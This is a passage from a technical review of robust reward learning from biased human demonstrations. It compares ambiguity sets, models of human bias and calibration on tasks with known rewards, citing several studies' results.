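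The method also assumes that the clean data aren't too spread out. Under this assumption, its bound on the learner's excess loss grows with $\rho+\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$, where $\rho$ is the radius of the ball and $d$ is the dimension of the data. If the loss depends on only a few linear features, their number replaces $d$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that, for Wasserstein distances of order below 2, this set can't express the field's most basic problem, estimating an average from corrupted data.

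Discarding unusual data can remove the evidence a learner needs. Suppose the driver leaves a 1.2-second gap on 90 trips and a two-second gap on the other ten, when he is well rested. A method that treats those ten trips as errors would discard the only ones that show what he wants. Bennouna and Van Parys note that suppressing outliers makes sense only if the designer can assume something about the clean data, such as limited variance. Their own adversary gives more weight to the trips on which the learner does badly, here the ten careful ones.

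Both sets do well on the problems they were designed for. Bennouna and Van Parys used theirs to choose portfolios of real shares, and it balanced risk and return better than four competing methods. Nietert and colleagues tested theirs on simple regression and classification tasks. Neither experiment compares a person's recorded choices with what they meant to do.

### Sets built from models of people

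A designer can also replace the ball with a short list $\mathcal{M}$ of ways in which people choose. For each model $m$ on the list, she finds the rewards $\mathcal{R}_m$ that would lead a person of that kind to behave as recorded. The robust learner then solves

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\ \max_{R\in\mathcal{R}_m}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}V_R(\pi')-V_R(\pi)\Big],$$

where $V_R(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. The bracket is the learner's shortfall, the value it loses by not following the best policy for that reward.

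Suppose a walker takes a reward of 1 beside him instead of walking ten steps to another reward of unknown size. What we can infer about the size of the distant reward depends on how steeply he discounts the future.

| Discount factor per step | Most the distant reward can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 9.3 |

A learner with a discount factor of 0.99 now faces the same choice. If it stays, its shortfall could be as large as 7.4, because the distant reward might be worth 9.3. If it walks, its shortfall is at most 1. So a learner that minimizes its worst-case shortfall walks, even though there may be no reward there.

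Averaging over the list can reverse this decision. Suppose the designer gives the factor of 0.99 a 90% probability and the other two 5% each, and treats every value up to the limit as equally likely. The distant reward is then worth 0.8 on average, or 0.73 after discounting, and the learner stays. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) takes the worst case over all rewards consistent with the feedback because it assumes no probabilities over them. It points out that the smallest worst-case loss may still be too large, in which case the learner needs more feedback or a weaker guarantee. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error may also be a reward that no model supports. If the coast is worth 4 under one model and −4 under another, that estimate is 0.

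The most permissive model on the list determines the worst case. If the designer adds the possibility that the walker never noticed the distant reward, that reward's value has no upper limit, and the learner will always walk. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which, whichever action the learner takes, some reward consistent with the demonstrations makes the shortfall arbitrarily large. The worst case therefore can't rank the actions unless the designer limits the size of the rewards. The paper's method uses the centre of the consistent rewards instead of the worst one.

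If a bias is missing from the list, the guarantee is lost without warning. Suppose the list stops at 0.9, and the learner can choose between the distant reward and a nearby one worth 4. Under every listed model the nearby reward is better, so the calculated worst-case shortfall is zero. But if the walker's factor is really 0.8 and the distant reward is worth 9, the learner loses 4.1.

The missing bias may also differ in kind from those in the set. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a two-week paper a month early but still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that can model only steep discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

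Theory and simulation differ on how accurate the list has to be. The standard models can't tolerate even a slight error in the discount factor, so the list doesn't safely cover a true factor that falls between two entries. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also doubts that any model of human behaviour will ever be free of errors. The simulations in *Human irrationality*, which create biased demonstrators by altering one part of the Bellman equation by varying amounts, are more encouraging. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed random mistakes. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, steep discounting and planning only a limited number of steps ahead, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. Assuming random mistakes was sometimes worse than ignoring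 the demonstrations and keeping the prior.

A learner with a good model of the demonstrator's bias can even use the bias as evidence about the reward. In one simulation, a driver merges into traffic, and the learner has to work out which of four rewards he has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the learner does barely better than guessing, with a log loss of 1.38 against 1.39. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if he cares enough about speed, and a learner that knows his horizon halves its log loss to 0.69. A learner that used a larger ball instead would guard against this difference in behaviour and gain nothing from it.

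A range of rationality levels is the easiest set to specify, but it gives the least protection against bias. The level $\beta$ multiplies the difference in reward between two options to give the log odds of choosing one over the other. If a driver choosing between two roads takes road A on 60% of mornings, the inferred reward advantage of A is 0.81 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.20 at $\beta = 2$. Road A has the higher reward at every level in between, so the range can't cover a bias that makes him usually take the road he likes less.

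The range does protect against overconfidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that overestimating $\beta$ is more dangerous than underestimating it. When someone picks an option worth 1 less than the best, the likelihood of the true reward is at most $e^{-\beta}$. This bound is 0.37 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.007 at $\beta = 5$, so a learner that assumes $\beta = 5$ comes close to ruling out the true reward after one such choice.

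Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, learn a set of parameters from people's decisions instead of writing a list, then recommend decisions that do well in the worst case over that set. Their guarantees cover both the true parameters and the decision maker's perception of them, which can differ, for example when a driver thinks a road is slower than it is. Because the set comes from recorded decisions, a habit common to all of them would still affect it.

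### Calibrating on tasks with known rewards

Known rewards supply the information that behaviour alone can't, because the designer can then work out the intended behaviour and compare it with the record. A study that sized an ambiguity set in this way could proceed as follows:

1. Pay people according to a published score on several tasks, and record what they do.
2. Compute what an unbiased person would do to earn that score.
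3. Measure the distance between each person's record and this intended behaviour, using the same distance as the ambiguity set.
4. Take a high percentile of these distances as the radius. With 19 people, the largest distance will also be enough for a twentieth with probability at least 95%, if all 20 come from the same population and do the same kind of task.
5. Test the set on new people and new rewards, and count how often it contains the intended behaviour.

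The radius would need no separate term for sampling error, because the measured distances already include it, provided the later records are as long as the calibration records. The study should also compare the true reward the learner earns with that of a learner that makes no allowance for bias, since a set that covers every bias can still leave the learner choosing at random.

Another approach uses demonstrations with known rewards to learn how people choose, then infers unknown rewards directly. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network with built-in planning steps to predict a demonstrator's policy from the reward. They simulated 8,000 demonstrations on 14×14 grids, gave the network the rewards for 7,000, and used the trained network to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned using the inferred rewards. The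 second column gives results for the same kind of network trained on demonstrators who make only random mistakes, and the third gives results for an exact planning algorithm that assumes nearly optimal behaviour.

| Simulated demonstrator | Learned from known rewards | Assumes random mistakes | Exact, assumes near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 86.9% | 73.9% | 98.1% |
| Gives in to nearby temptations | 91.1% | 74.4% | 96.1% |
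| Overconfident | 82.1% | 70.7% | 97.5% |
| Gives in to temptations, with random mistakes | 98.5% | 77.3% | 47.7% |
| Overconfident, with random mistakes | 79.2% | 84.1% | 8.7% |
| Average of all 12 demonstrators | 89.5% | 79.7% | 71.9% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. That is true for demonstrators who made no random mistakes. The exact method did better on them, even when they were biased, because they usually still reached the best square, which was all the learner needed to know. But the exact method failed badly on most of the demonstrators who also made random mistakes, so the learned planner did much better on average.

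They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together with no known rewards. This earned 86.4% on average when the network first learned to imitate optimal agents. Without that step it earned 2.6%, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does not model the demonstrator. It trains a network on behaviour with known rewards to predict the reward of any state from demonstrations. If most people in the training data who left a 1.2-second gap were rewarded for leaving two seconds, the network would learn to infer that someone who leaves 1.2 seconds wants to leave two. It predicts an average over the rewards that go with such behaviour, so it offers no worst-case protection, but the average is centred on the intended behaviour rather than the recorded one. The method came close to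 the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark.

Each of these approaches assumes that the bias carries over from the calibration tasks to the new one. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues require the same kind of behaviour in training and in use, but they don't need to know what kind it is.

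### Tests on people

Shah and colleagues and *Human irrationality* used only simulated demonstrators. The latter explains that real ones are difficult to study because an experimenter can't choose which biases a person has, and can't check the inferred reward without knowing what the person really wants. If asked, the person may give a biased answer.

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on people. Seven users each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards on a grid. The researchers fitted $\beta$ to the data for four of the rewards and used it to infer the fifth. They deliberately made demonstrations hard with a slippery control, and for these the fitted $\beta$ led to better inferred rewards than the usual default of 1. It made little difference for comparisons because the users answered them almost perfectly.

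One fitted number can't represent the direction of a bias, and the same paper's simulations show how this limits reward learning. With short-sighted demonstrators, the fitted level gave better rewards than the default but much worse ones than a learner that knew the bias exactly. With optimistic demonstrators, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, it gave no improvement. The best-fitting level was nearly the same for every reward when demonstrators were short-sighted. When they were optimistic, it varied with the reward, so a level measured on one task didn't suit the next.

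Schwarzer and colleagues list several earlier studies that used human demonstrations with known rewards, mostly to estimate how random people's choices are or what they believe about the dynamics. Like the study with seven users, these fit the parameters of a model. They don't measure the gap between people's behaviour and their intentions in the distance an ambiguity set would use, so a designer can't take $b_0$ from them.

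That measurement would also require people to adopt the experimenter's reward as their own, which Ghosal and colleagues warn may be hard outside settings such as driving simulators. Their sample of seven would also have been small for this purpose. The guaranteed probability that an eighth person's gap is no larger than the largest of the seven is only 87.5%, and this holds only for tasks like the ones in the study.
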